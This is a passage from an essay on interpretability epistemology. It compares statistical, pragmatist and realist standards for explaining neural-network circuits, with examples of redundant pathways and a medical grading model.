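Much of the apparent disagreement is about emphasis. A pragmatist can run null tests, a realist can report uncertainty, and the statistical framework can include a preference for simple explanations by restricting which explanations to consider. The differences appear when two explanations fit the evidence equally well, as "A only" and "B only" do on ordinary inputs.

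Researchers following the statistical programme would report every circuit that fits. Someone who relied on simplicity would drop "A and B", even though it is the right answer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also value accuracy on new data, so they would presumably accept the larger circuit once someone had forced A to 1, but simplicity would have given them no reason to force it. A realist would have a reason, because realists hold that the system contains two routes whether or not anyone has found them.

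For a pragmatist, whether "A only" is good enough depends on the task. It is good enough for predicting the output, but not for stopping an unwanted behaviour, because B would keep the behaviour going after a developer removed A. The developer would soon notice this if the behaviour was common, but could go on believing the repair had worked if it appeared once in a million conversations. Usefulness is therefore a weaker guide to rare faults than to common ones, which gives the realist's habit of looking for further mechanisms practical value when faults are rare.

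Realists and pragmatists still disagree about explanations that no possible experiment could tell apart. A realist can say that one of them is true and that we will never know which. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* holds that an explanation of a network is correct only relative to someone's purpose, although one explanation can be objectively best once that purpose is fixed. The disagreement resembles Isaac and Chang's dispute over temperature, and it does not affect which experiments anyone should run.

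Researchers also disagree about what counts as an interpretation. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept only explanations that trace a chain of causes inside the network, which rules out SPEX because it treats the model as a black box. Sanchez and Yu, who care more about whether the people affected can understand and challenge an explanation, give SPEX partial credit. For example, CD-T picked out parts of a model that grades prostate cancer from pathology reports. Urologists judged the words it highlighted medically relevant, but Sanchez and Yu found no clear evidence that doctors could connect the model's internal parts with a clinical reason for the grade.

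The statistical framework tests whether an explanation matches the network. By design, it doesn't test whether people understand the explanation, so a method could pass every test and still not help a patient who wants to dispute a diagnosis. For an automatic alarm that nobody needs to dispute, accuracy may be enough.
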